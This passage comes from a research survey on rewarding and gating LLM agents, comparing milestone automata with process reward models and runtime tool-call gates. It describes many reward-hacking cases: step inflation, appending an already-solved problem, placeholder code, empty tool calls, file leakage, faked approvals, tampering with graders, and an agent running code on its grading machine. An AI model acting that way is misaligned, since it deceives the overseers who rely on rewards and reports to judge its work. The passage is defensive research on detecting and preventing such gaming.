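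*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, which draws milestones from the agent's own successful runs. A language model turns a successful run on a phone into an ordered list of events, such as "Search button clicked". A pointer marks the next milestone, and at each step a small text model compares it with a description of the agent's action. If the two are similar enough, the agent receives a reward and the pointer advances.

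This is an automaton with one state per milestone and a text-similarity test as its labelling function. But the states form a single chain, with no branches, no *violated* state and no transitions back to earlier states, so a withdrawn approval would not move the pointer. During training, the language model also rewrites the milestones to match any better route the agent finds. This helps with phone menus but is dangerous for refunds, where the shorter route may skip the approval.

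*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each web task in advance and later checks which ones a run completed. A second model then learns to predict progress between subgoals. For example, if a run completes the first two of three subgoals at steps 2 and 4, step 3 is labeled 0.5, halfway between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent's extra reward is the change in predicted progress. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the potential is learned and the reward omits the discount factor, so the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't strictly apply.

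On 165 web tasks, Gemma3-12B succeeded 43.0% of the time with MiRA and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier training method that has no subgoals. The subgoals were a good guide to progress, since 79% of the runs that completed all of them succeeded. They would have made poor rules, because only 60% of successful runs had completed every subgoal, and an automaton that required them all would have rejected the other 40%. Wang, Gooding and colleagues explain that agents sometimes found valid routes around a subgoal, though mistakes by the checker could also account for some of these cases.

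At the other extreme, some tasks allow an exact check of every move. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, train Qwen3-4B on three games. In Sudoku, a move earns 1 if it matches the puzzle's only solution. In Minesweeper, a program calculates which squares are safest, and in tic-tac-toe, a program searches for the best move. These checks are stronger than an automaton's because they identify good moves among the permitted ones. The refund monitor only checks whether a move is permitted, so it would let an agent in *approved* look up the same order thirty times.

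The checks have to be accurate. The tic-tac-toe program normally simulated 10,000 games per move. When Yuan and colleagues reduced this to 100, the agent played worse after training than before, and its average score on seven general reasoning benchmarks fell from 60.9 to 58.5. Few business tasks have anything like a Sudoku solution to compare with, so this approach has limited use.

### How models game a PRM

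The best-documented cases come from mathematics, where it's easy to tell whether a higher reward means better answers. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with this reward:

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution)

The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, a behaviour called *step inflation*. If one of four steps is wrong, 75% of the steps are correct. Splitting the other three into nineteen raises this to 95%, but the solution still contains the same mistake. Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model learned to do the opposite, *step reduction*. It put the entire solution into one step, so one favourable verdict earned the full step reward.

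In the worst failure, which involved no steps, the model had no limits on format and appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded that problem instead and gave perfect scores, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

Rahman and colleagues dealt with appending by requiring exactly one answer and nothing after it. Step inflation and step reduction appeared in versions that had no penalty tied to the steps. One simple fix was to use only the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on the correct answers, so a PRM can be a good training signal. But the model then received no separate reward for individual steps. A more selective version, which ignored steps whose verdict disagreed with the overall result, scored about three points higher on the three benchmarks where they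 compared the two.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found a simpler form of the problem. When they combined a PRM's step scores into one reward for the whole solution, the scores kept rising during training while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The PRM was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

VeriGate uses the PRM only when every solution in a GRPO group is wrong. If some are right, the model learns from the correct answers alone. Lean4AgenticRL limits its stage rewards in a similar way. In the failed groups, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then compares these sums across the group. Average accuracy rose by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

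Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, changes nothing. But if a model learns a style that raises every step score by 0.1, the first step's sum rises by 0.5 in a five-step solution and by 1 in a ten-step solution. The proof doesn't cover this case, so longer solutions could still benefit. The PRM's scores are also decisive only on the hardest problems, where they are least accurate.

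For agents, the evidence is less direct. In Xi and colleagues' experiments on WebShop, widening the search with an outcome reward model lowered the smaller agent's success rate from 19.5% to 8.0%, probably because the wider search found more runs that the reward model scored too highly. AgentPRM's results improved as the search widened, but a search optimizes against a scorer much less than thousands of training updates do.

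### What researchers have compared directly

Zheng and colleagues come closest to comparing an automaton with a PRM. As well as ADMIRE's changing milestones, they tested a fixed list written by people, and a process reward in which a model scores each step. The table shows success rates on two sets of phone tasks for agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
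|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome only | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Process reward | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Fixed human milestones | 28.4 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| ADMIRE's milestones | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

The fixed milestones beat the process reward in all four columns, clearly for the larger agent and only slightly for the smaller one. This result favours explicit stages, but the milestones were simple chains, a text model detected when the agent reached them, and ADMIRE's credit assignment may explain part of the lead.

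Yuan and colleagues compared exact checks with step rewards estimated from Monte Carlo rollouts. After training, the agent solved 56% of Sudoku puzzles with exact checks, 48% with outcome reward alone and 35% with rollout estimates, so the noisy step rewards were worse than no step rewards. GLARE's automaton rewards also beat language-model judges on ALFWorld, but those judges were not process reward models trained for the task.

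None of these studies compares training an agent with a hand-written automaton that has branches and violations to training the same agent with a learned PRM, using the same tasks and the same budget for rules or labels. They also don't count how many procedural violations remain after training with each kind of reward, which is what a shop would most want to know.

### Choosing by task

Until somebody runs that experiment, the choice has to rest on the features of the task:

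| | An automaton suits | A PRM suits |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A stable order that the agent must follow | Open-ended work with many good routes |
| Evidence | Tool calls, arguments and database records | The meaning of a message or the quality of a choice |
| Labels | Few recorded runs, but somebody who knows the rules | Many runs with reliable outcomes, or a good simulator |
| Compute | Checks on every call at almost no cost | Tasks valuable enough to justify running a model at each step |
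| Faults | Verdicts that somebody must explain or correct | Rankings where occasional errors are tolerable |

The first row should usually determine the choice. A PRM trained on outcomes is the wrong tool if the order of events is itself a requirement, because even an accurate one estimates whether a run will succeed, not whether the agent was allowed to act. But if the order is only one person's idea of a good route, an automaton will penalise agents for finding a better one, as MiRA's subgoals would have.

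A process reward model (PRM) is more useful for scoring how good a step was, which has no yes-or-no answer, than for checks that depend on what text means. A monitor can also make such checks by having a language-model judge decide whether a single proposition is true.

Whether a PRM is worth its labels and compute depends on how many different tasks it must cover. An expert may need some days to write and test a few dozen rules, while even AgentPRM's economical method needs 16 complete runs per task and a model to train on them. But the rules cover only one procedure, so a company with thousands of different tasks may find it cheaper to train one PRM than to write thousands of automata. When a procedure changes, an automaton needs only an edited rule, while a PRM needs new runs and retraining, and testing is then the only way to check whether it has learned the change.

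Many agents will need both. For the jacket request, a PRM could rank searches and products, where a mistake wastes a little time. An automaton could check that the agent never places an order before the customer has agreed to the item and the price.

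## Whether explicit structure reduces reward hacking

An automaton can require a customer to agree before an order is placed, but it receives only a label for that agreement. If an agent can produce the label without asking the customer, the requirement has no effect. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to produce the labels without doing the work they represent.

### The equal-label argument

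Let L(τ) be the sequence of propositions that the labelling function returns for a trace τ. Suppose the process reward r depends on the trace only through that sequence:

r(τ) = g(L(τ))

If two runs produce the same sequence of labels, L(τ₁) = L(τ₂), they receive the same reward, r(τ₁) = r(τ₂). Both start in the same automaton state, and each label triggers the same transition and earns the same reward. Adding states or changing the rewards therefore can't separate the two runs. The designer has to change the labelling function, for instance by splitting *approve* into "the case notes mention an approval" and "the approvals database holds one".

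Training favours whichever route produces the rewarded sequence more reliably. Suppose honest work produces it 60% of the time and an empty imitation 95% of the time. If a GRPO group contains eight runs of each kind, the honest runs get an average advantage of about −0.42 and the empty ones about +0.42. This can happen only if the model sometimes tries the empty route, since training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears.

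The argument also shows the limits of treating labelling errors as random noise, as Parac and colleagues do. Noise is a sensible model for a robot's sensors. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a mining agent that mistakes another mineral for gold, heads to the depot and fails the task, gaining nothing from its mistake. But suppose a judge wrongly reports an approval in 2% of messages overall and in 90% of messages with a certain wording. An agent that earns reward from the label can learn to use that wording, which would raise the judge's error rate on its runs above 2%.

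### How much process reward is too much

Most training rewards also include the outcome. With a weight w on the process, the total is

w × process + (1 − w) × outcome

Take the refund agent again. The genuine route is to ask a supervisor, who sometimes refuses or answers too late, so the agent earns both rewards with probability 0.6 and otherwise neither. The empty route is to write "approved" in the case notes. This triggers the right events with probability 0.95, but a later review by the accounts department accepts the refund with probability only 0.1. The expected rewards are

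genuine: 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6

empty: 0.95w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.85w

The empty route wins once w exceeds 0.5/0.85, or about 59%. If the task becomes harder and the genuine route works only 30% of the time, the threshold falls to about 24%. A perfect review, which never accepts an empty run, raises the original threshold only to 63%. Repairing the proposition has a much larger effect, because the empty route loses at every weight if it triggers the events less than 60% of the time.

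Elkoussy and Perez based 75% of their training reward on compliance and similarity to a gold trace, which would be too much in this example. But their rules also checked the calls' arguments, so an agent couldn't earn full marks with empty calls.

Something like this happened in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which trained video-editing agents with a process reward from a judge. With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. Training cut off 44.1% of the runs before they delivered a result, compared with 0.3% under outcome reward alone. The process reward was useful early in training but harmful later, and reducing its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mostly solved the problem. On three of the four types of task, the agent then scored 0.568, about the same as under outcome reward alone (0.559). On the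 fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 under outcome reward alone.

### Which exploits an automaton closes

| Exploit | Refund example | Effect of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Paying before the approval | Closes it if the labels are right |
| Repeated loop | Provoking withdrawals to earn the approval bonus again | Closes it if the reward is for acceptance only or uses correct shaping |
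| Empty triggering | Writing "approved" in the case notes | Leaves it open |
| Harm that no proposition describes | Refunding the wrong card | Leaves it open |

Closing the first exploit can make the third more common. An agent that can no longer skip approval needs the *approve* label, and faking the label may be easier than getting a supervisor to agree.

Some real exploits fit more than one row. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman found that sequence manipulation was the most common category, accounting for 31% of exploits. This category seems to concern the order of steps, but an exploit in it also counts as empty triggering when the agent fakes the files from the steps it skipped, as in the machine-learning pipeline described earlier.

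The next most common category, at 24%, was leakage, in which the agent finds answers in files that happen to be near the task. The order of its steps may be normal. A proposition for reading files outside the task folder would catch this, but someone has to think to include it. In a third category, tampering, the agent changes the code or settings that measure its work. An automaton is no use if the agent can edit the labelling function, so that function has to run where the agent can't access it.

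### Tool calls that do no work

The clearest case of empty triggering comes from a preliminary experiment in *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a vision-language model that could write Python code to examine images. Without a bonus for using tools, the model gradually stopped writing code and answered directly. With a bonus for generating code, it first wrote programs that worked, but later settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. Useful and empty programs both received the label "wrote code", and empty ones were easier to write. Requiring the code to run without errors would not have prevented this, because an empty program also runs without errors.

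*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two agents that crop large images before answering questions about small objects in them. For each correct answer, GPT-4o checked whether any of the agent's crops contained the object. At least one crop did for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Some of the bad crops may be mistakes, and the paper presents reward hacking as a hypothesis. Still, a monitor with the proposition "the agent cropped the image before answering" would have accepted all the runs in which the crops missed the object.

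Several later experiments found that rewarding tool calls produces more calls but little extra accuracy. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for successful runs with tool calls pushed tool use towards 100% but improved accuracy only marginally. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added a bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer with a tool call. With this bonus, one model's calls corrected more errors but also caused more. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that most calls were for questions that a model without tools already answered correctly. The tool calls in these experiments were therefore poor evidence that the tools had helped, though the agents weren't necessarily cheating.

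*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called *tool-call hacking*, in which an agent that researches questions with search tools earns reward for well-formed calls and correct answers while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper's baseline agent, DeepResearcher+, was rewarded only for format and answers. Its tools were a web search that returned titles and short snippets, a browser that opened pages, and one other source. After training, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% used the browser.

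Ma and colleagues measured the collapse in tool choice, but this doesn't show that the agent ignored its search results, because it may have found the snippets sufficient. In a more direct test, they replaced the content of a tool's response with the single word "content", and the baseline went on as if it had found the information it wanted. They describe this as a consistent pattern but give only one example and no rate.

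### Empty steps in Lean4AgenticRL

When Wang and colleagues designed Lean4AgenticRL, they expected the agent to game the language-model judge that decides whether a stage is complete. For example, if a stage requires several attempts to fix and retry, the agent could simply run the same test again and again. The call penalties are there to prevent this. Their exact checks flag steps such as:

- a third consecutive run of the same command
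- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps without any action before the end of the run

An agent can't earn anything by passing these checks, so they don't create a new target.

When trained without the checks, the agent learned to satisfy the judge by printing text, repeating read-only commands and running placeholders. These steps filled the context without helping to solve the task. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the original model, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than one trained with the checks.

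This happened even though completing stages can never make up for failing the task, probably because stage rewards still count in groups where every run fails, and GRPO's normalisation amplifies them there. An honest attempt that fails then gets less reward than an empty one that convinces the judge. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results and suggests that giving process reward a small weight is not a reliable defence.

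With the checks in place, Wang and colleagues observed almost no hacking of the kinds the checks cover. But the same rules both penalize and count hacking, so a new kind of empty step would be neither penalized nor counted. They also had Claude Fable 5.1 review 5,912 of the judge's stage verdicts, and it disagreed with 4.8% of them. That average is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the agent had learned to seek out the judge's mistakes. It would be more useful to know how many accepted stages a reviewer would reject early in training and late in training.

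### Hacking rates and hardened environments

Thaman's benchmark gives the best evidence on the effect of repairing the tests. It compares ordinary environments with hardened ones, which randomise intermediate outputs, verify each step explicitly, grade more strictly using protected files, and restrict file access. On average, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could mostly succeed without exploits.

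Stricter grading reduced exploits by 41.5%, more than any other single measure. Restricting file access came second, at 36.9%. Explicit step verification, the measure most like an automaton, evidently reduced exploits less than either. This suggests that protecting the tests matters more than adding structure on top of them, although all the measures together did far better than any one alone.

The benchmark also supports the idea that agents cheat more when honest work gets harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median successful honest run needed 23 tool calls instead of 12. None of the 13 models exploited less on the harder tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, though the second change is too small to be significant on its own.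 Making the genuine route harder has the same effect in the refund example. However, the benchmark tested finished models without training them on its tasks, so it measures their tendency to exploit rather than the effect of a particular reward.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 3,000 trials in which agents repaired faults in realistic business software. One set of hidden checks tested whether the service worked under continuing traffic. A second set tested whether the repair survived a restart, left protected data intact and stayed within the permitted changes. Of the 2,129 trials that passed the first set, 990 (about 46%) failed the second.

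Most of this probably isn't reward hacking. Many agents made a correct repair and then undid it, for instance by moving a maintenance job to another unsafe time. But the result shows how much an outcome check can miss, since a reward based only on the first set of checks would have credited all 990.

Fu and colleagues also asked four language models to look for reward hacking in the recorded trials. Of the 2,272 trials that all four judged, the share flagged for any suspicious behaviour ranged from 15.0% (Claude Opus 5) to 68.3% (GPT-6 Astra), and the share flagged for a serious exploit ranged from 0% to 3.2%. The judges disagree too much for these figures to give a precise hacking rate, and the comparison excludes trials that any judge refused to assess.

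A small stress test by Fu and colleagues is more informative about labels. They modified one task so that the fault returned about once a second and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had run a test that happened to succeed between two faults, so the report was mistaken but not a lie. A monitor with the proposition "the agent reports success" would have accepted all 11 runs. The outcome checks, which correspond to the proposition "the service works under continuing traffic", rejected them.

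Hidden checks also need protection. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena's tasks, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it. The environment had a security flaw, and the designers had left out information the agent needed to submit its work. Incident-Arena doesn't compare hardened and ordinary versions of its tasks, so only Thaman's benchmark measures how much hardening helps.

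### Whether moving the weak point is progress

Explicit structure can be useful even if it doesn't remove all exploits, because when an agent games a named proposition, somebody can read the test, see what it accepted and repair it. In Lean4AgenticRL, a short list of rules was enough to suppress the agent's repeated commands. A learned process reward model has no corresponding line to edit, and retraining it may introduce new errors elsewhere.

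However, each repair can create another weak point. Hou and colleagues check whether a crop contains useful evidence, which is much better than checking only whether the agent made a crop. But an agent can pass this check by cropping almost the whole image, so they also penalise large, uninformative crops. That repair was easy because somebody anticipated the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them. Few designers would have anticipated the case in which a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to make it look as if it had succeeded.

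*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the pessimistic case mathematically. Under five assumptions, it proves that an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover. It also proves that coverage falls towards zero as an agent gets more tools, because the number of aspects grows combinatorially while the evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Suppose, for example, that every pair of tools needs its own test and the designers write one test per tool. Coverage is then 22% with ten tools (10 of 45 pairs) and 11% with twenty (20 of 190).

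This objection is serious for general-purpose agents but weaker for a refund agent, because the shop can limit the agent to a handful of tools and doesn't need a separate test for every combination. A single rule against refunds to unknown cards covers every sequence of calls that ends in such a refund. Thaman also found that a finite round of repairs can remove most of the exploits that current models find, but expects further hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve.

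Moving the weak point probably helps when a few propositions cover the task and the shop can check them against its records. The benefit is much less clear when most of the propositions depend on a language-model judge, because finding and fixing the judge's mistakes is almost as hard as repairing a learned reward.

### Making empty runs less rewarding

The most direct defence is to base propositions on the state of the world instead of the agent's actions. In the chained version of Thaman's benchmark, the grader recomputes the results of earlier tasks, so a made-up file with the right format doesn't count as a finished step. In the refund example, the monitor should read *approve* from the approvals database, which the agent can't edit. Hou and colleagues similarly show their judge only the question and the tool's output. They first tried judging the agent's own code and reasoning, but this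 was expensive and unreliable. Their trained agent made relevant image crops much more often, without losing accuracy.

Another defence, *outcome gating*, gives process reward only to runs that succeed. In the refund example, an empty run then earns something at most 10% of the time, so it loses to the genuine route's 60% at every weight. *H²R* (2026) compared three versions of this on mathematics problems:

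| Process reward for wrong answers | Accuracy | Wrong answers with high process scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (hard gate) | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Reduced (soft gate) | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| Full (no gate) | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The paper calls the last column the reward-hacking rate. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the gate helped than the zero in that column, because a hard gate never gives process credit to wrong answers. *ReCode* (2025) uses the same kind of gate, giving process credit only to programs that pass their tests. *HaPRL* (2026) multiplies the outcome by a score for how well the agent gathered its evidence, so a well-supported answer gets a higher reward than a lucky one.

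But gating gives no signal when every run fails, which is when GRPO most needs one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a gate stopped reward hacking in its experiments, but warns that the method works only if a fair share of runs earn some outcome reward. If too few do, it recommends starting with supervised examples, partial credit or easier tasks. Lean4AgenticRL does use process reward in groups where every run fails, and it needed its extra checks to prevent empty steps. In those groups, a designer could compromise by using only the propositions with the strictest tests.

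Gating also fails if empty runs often succeed. Suppose the accounts department accepted 70% of refunds that had a fake approval. The empty route would earn about 0.67 (if the two events are independent) and beat the genuine route even with a gate. The image agents had this problem because they could often answer correctly without a useful crop. *FaithEyes* (2026) points out that a bonus for correct answers with a tool call gives useful and useless calls the same credit. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a small language model to judge whether each call was necessary and penalises those that weren't. As in Lean4AgenticRL, there is no reward for passing the check, because such a reward would only encourage more calls.

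Ma and colleagues' method, Proof-of-Use, tests whether the agent depends on its evidence by changing that evidence. After each search, the agent has to declare whether the result was useful and cite the passages it relied on. The citations earn reward if they are valid and consistent with the declaration. An agent could satisfy this emptily by always declaring the results useless and citing nothing. So the training program also picks one step per run and alters the search result. If the agent had called the result useful, the program replaces the cited passages with irrelevant ones and measures the probability q of a "useful" verdict before and after:

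reward = q before − q after

An agent earns 0.7 if the probability it gives to "useful" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and nothing if it says "useful" regardless. If the agent had called the result useless, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in that probability.

The resulting agent answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions and 78.0% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for DeepResearcher+. It also beat DeepResearcher+ on all five question sets from outside the training data. Changing two steps per run instead of one gave more stable training and better final results. However, Proof-of-Use also started from runs written by GPT-5 and added a reward for answers that the cited evidence supports, so the comparison with DeepResearcher+ doesn't isolate the effect of changing the evidence.

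The test checks only that the agent's verdict on a passage depends on the passage, so the final answer could still come from memory. The inserted passage needs to look relevant but need not be true, so the reward could also make an agent too trusting. A refund simulator could test behaviour more directly by changing "approval granted" to "approval refused" and checking whether the agent still pays the refund.

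Finally, a developer can keep some propositions out of the reward and use them only for audits. DeepEyes's training didn't reward relevant crops, and Hou and colleagues' audit found that 43% of its correct answers had none. For refunds, the reward could use the case record while an audit compares a sample of runs with the approvals database. If the reward and the audit agree at first but diverge during training, the agent has probably found a way to earn the reward without doing the task. This works less well if the developer keeps choosing the model version with the best audit score, because the audit then becomes a target too.

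### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the automaton and then counts what is left. A good experiment would train the same model on the same simulated refund tasks with four different rewards:

| | Propositions about actions | Propositions about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered checklist | Share of required calls made | Share of required facts that hold |
| Automaton | Required calls in a valid order | Required facts in a valid order |

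The checklist is the right comparison because it uses the same propositions as the automaton and omits only their order. All four versions should give the process the same weight and train for the same number of steps. A fifth could use a process reward model that cost as much to train as the rules cost to write. The simulator would record every real approval and payment. Reviewers would use those records to sort the exploits into the four classes, without knowing which reward the agent had trained on.

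If the automaton only shifts exploits from one kind to the other, wrong-order violations should fall and empty triggering should rise by about as much. If it removes exploits, the total should fall. Comparing the two columns would show whether better propositions reduce reward hacking more than better structure does, as Thaman's results suggest. The researchers should also vary the weight on process reward and the difficulty of honest work, since both affect whether honest work or an exploit earns more reward.

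Detecting a fall from 6% to 3% would take about 750 runs for each reward. It would also take more than one training run, because a single model may or may not discover an exploit. The most useful extension would be to repeat the process, giving engineers a fixed number of hours after each round to repair what the reviewers had found before the model trained again. If exploits kept falling over five or six rounds, that would be good evidence that named propositions make repair easier, whereas a steady number of new exploits in each round would support the pessimists.

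## Blocking a tool call that breaks a rule

An agent trained with a carefully designed reward may still attempt a forbidden refund, so a shop may also want a gate that checks each call before the tool runs. Unlike a scorer, the gate must allow or block a call without any record of what the agent does next.

### One gated call

In the bad refund run, a supervisor has withdrawn the approval and the monitor is back in *authenticated*. At step 4 the agent proposes a $40 refund. The gate then works as follows:

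1. It holds the call, so the refund tool does not run yet.
2. The labelling function computes the propositions that depend only on the call and the run so far. *Refund* holds. Propositions about the payment's result have to wait.
3. The gate advances a copy of the monitor. From *authenticated*, *refund* leads to *violated*.
4. No continuation can repair that state, so the gate rejects the call and discards the copy. The real monitor stays in *authenticated*.
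5. The agent receives a message in place of the tool's result, such as "refund rejected: the approval was withdrawn, so request a new one".

If the supervisor approves again and the agent repeats the call, the copy moves to *refunded*. The gate then saves the new state and lets the tool run.

The gate needs to discard the copy because a monitor can't leave the *violated* state. If the gate saved that state, it would have to reject every later action, including a request for a new approval. The log should still record the rejected attempt so the shop can see how often its agent tries to pay without approval.

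ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, follows this procedure. It blocks the call by default, but a contract can instead redirect the agent to a safe alternative or escalate the call to a person. The message to the agent includes the contract's name, a brief explanation of the problem and, where possible, a suggested next step. ContrAgent can also withhold a bad result from the agent, but this does not undo anything the tool has already done.

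A supervisor could still withdraw the approval in the short gap between the check and the payment. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, which is reasonable in a benchmark but not in a busy shop. The refund tool can close the gap by checking the approval again in the same database transaction as the payment.

### What a gate can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. He proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations happen at a definite step and cannot be repaired by any later step.

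The reason is that a monitor cannot know what the program will do next. Suppose a partial run t breaks a rule, but some continuation u would repair it. The program might stop right after t, so the monitor has to reject t, and it thereby also rejects the acceptable run tu. An exactly enforceable rule must therefore satisfy this condition:

if t breaks the rule, then tu breaks it for every continuation u

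Every violation must also appear after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a moment to act.

The rule "no refund before approval" meets both conditions. "Every refund is eventually confirmed" does not, because the agent breaks it from the time it pays a refund until it sends the confirmation. To prevent even this temporary violation, a gate would have to block every refund.

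A deadline for a required action helps only partly, because a gate can block other actions but can't force that one. Schneider gives the example of an automaton that, once a customer has paid, blocks every action by the seller except delivering the service. The seller can still avoid delivering it by not acting. Similarly, a gate can reject every call after a refund except the confirmation, but the agent can end the run without sending it.

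A gate also cannot enforce some safety properties. "The agent confirms within 60 seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing even when the gate blocks a call. The gate could enforce a limit counted in the agent's steps, because it controls those.

These limits apply to gates but not to training. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that constraints added during training can include rules about what must eventually happen. Training makes it more likely that these rules will be followed but doesn't guarantee it.

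A monitor can enforce more policies if it can change the program's actions. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) compare monitors that can only halt a program with others that can suppress single actions, insert new ones, or do both. They require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning its output always obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey. If the program could take any action and the monitor must pass on each acceptable one immediately, the extra powers make no difference, and the monitor can enforce only safety properties.

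The extra powers help when two different runs count as equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of San Francisco's cable cars, where a passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without showing a ticket, the monitor inserts the action "show the ticket to the driver". If the passenger was going to show it later anyway, showing it twice does no harm.

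A shop could treat confirmations the same way and have the gate send a standard message after every successful payment. The refund monitor already accepts a second confirmation from the agent. But a gate cannot insert a supervisor's approval, because it has no way to produce a genuine one.

### Duties still open at the end

When the agent tries to finish with duties unmet, ContrAgent sends it a list of what it still has to do. For a rule with a one-step deadline, ContrAgent sends a reminder as soon as the duty arises and rejects any other action.

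When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, checks whether the run may end. If a required call is missing, the run ends with an error status.

Neither method guarantees that the customer gets a confirmation. A reminder is useless if the agent has crashed or used up its steps. The program that runs the agent therefore needs its own fallback, such as sending the standard message or opening a case for a staff member.

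### Three ways to build the gate

In *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The proposed transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the response is to ask the user. The other possible responses are to stop the run, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider.

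These rules are easy to read, but the language has no operators for the order of events. Conditions are ordinary Python functions that can read the run so far, so a developer could put the refund automaton inside one. The rule itself would then show only "approval is missing", and the logic about withdrawals would be in the Python function.

Agent-C checks each call as the model writes it. A logic solver takes the trace, the proposed call and all the rules, and determines whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules together. Agent-C would therefore reject the cancellation in the earlier ticket example, where ContrAgent misses the conflict. It also rejects a call if the solver does not reach an answer within two minutes.

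When Agent-C rejects a call from an open model, it can rewind the text to just before the tool's name and have the model write a different call. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with a closed model Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-8B discarded an average of 18 tokens per call to the model with rewinding and 257 with resending. It also completed more tasks within the rules with rewinding (42.1%) than with resending (36.5%).

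Rewinding has a drawback for refunds. It removes the rejected call from the text, so the agent gets no explanation unless it runs out of attempts. The model then writes another likely call, which may be permitted but not sensible. For example, if no rule covers store credit, an agent that can't pay the refund might issue $40 of credit instead.

ContrAgent keeps its rules outside the model and needs no access to token probabilities, so it works the same way with open and closed models.

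### Results on shop, airline and service tasks

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on risky programming requests and on household tasks for a simulated robot. With the rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For the programming agent, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers allowed 58 of them after judging them harmless. A gate that stopped the run at every flag would have blocked those 58 too.

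Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, plus 34 adversarial tasks in which the user wants something the policy forbids. *Conformance* is the share of runs that obeyed the specified policies. *Utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking them. *Harm* is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent broke the policy and did what the user wanted. Each cell gives the percentage without and with Agent-C:

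| Model and tasks | Conformance | Utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial shop | 23.5 → 100 | | 29.4 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial airline | 47.1 → 100 | | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | |
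| GPT-5, adversarial shop | 70.6 → 100 | | 3.9 → 0 |
| GPT-5, adversarial airline | 78.4 → 100 | | 2.0 → 0 |

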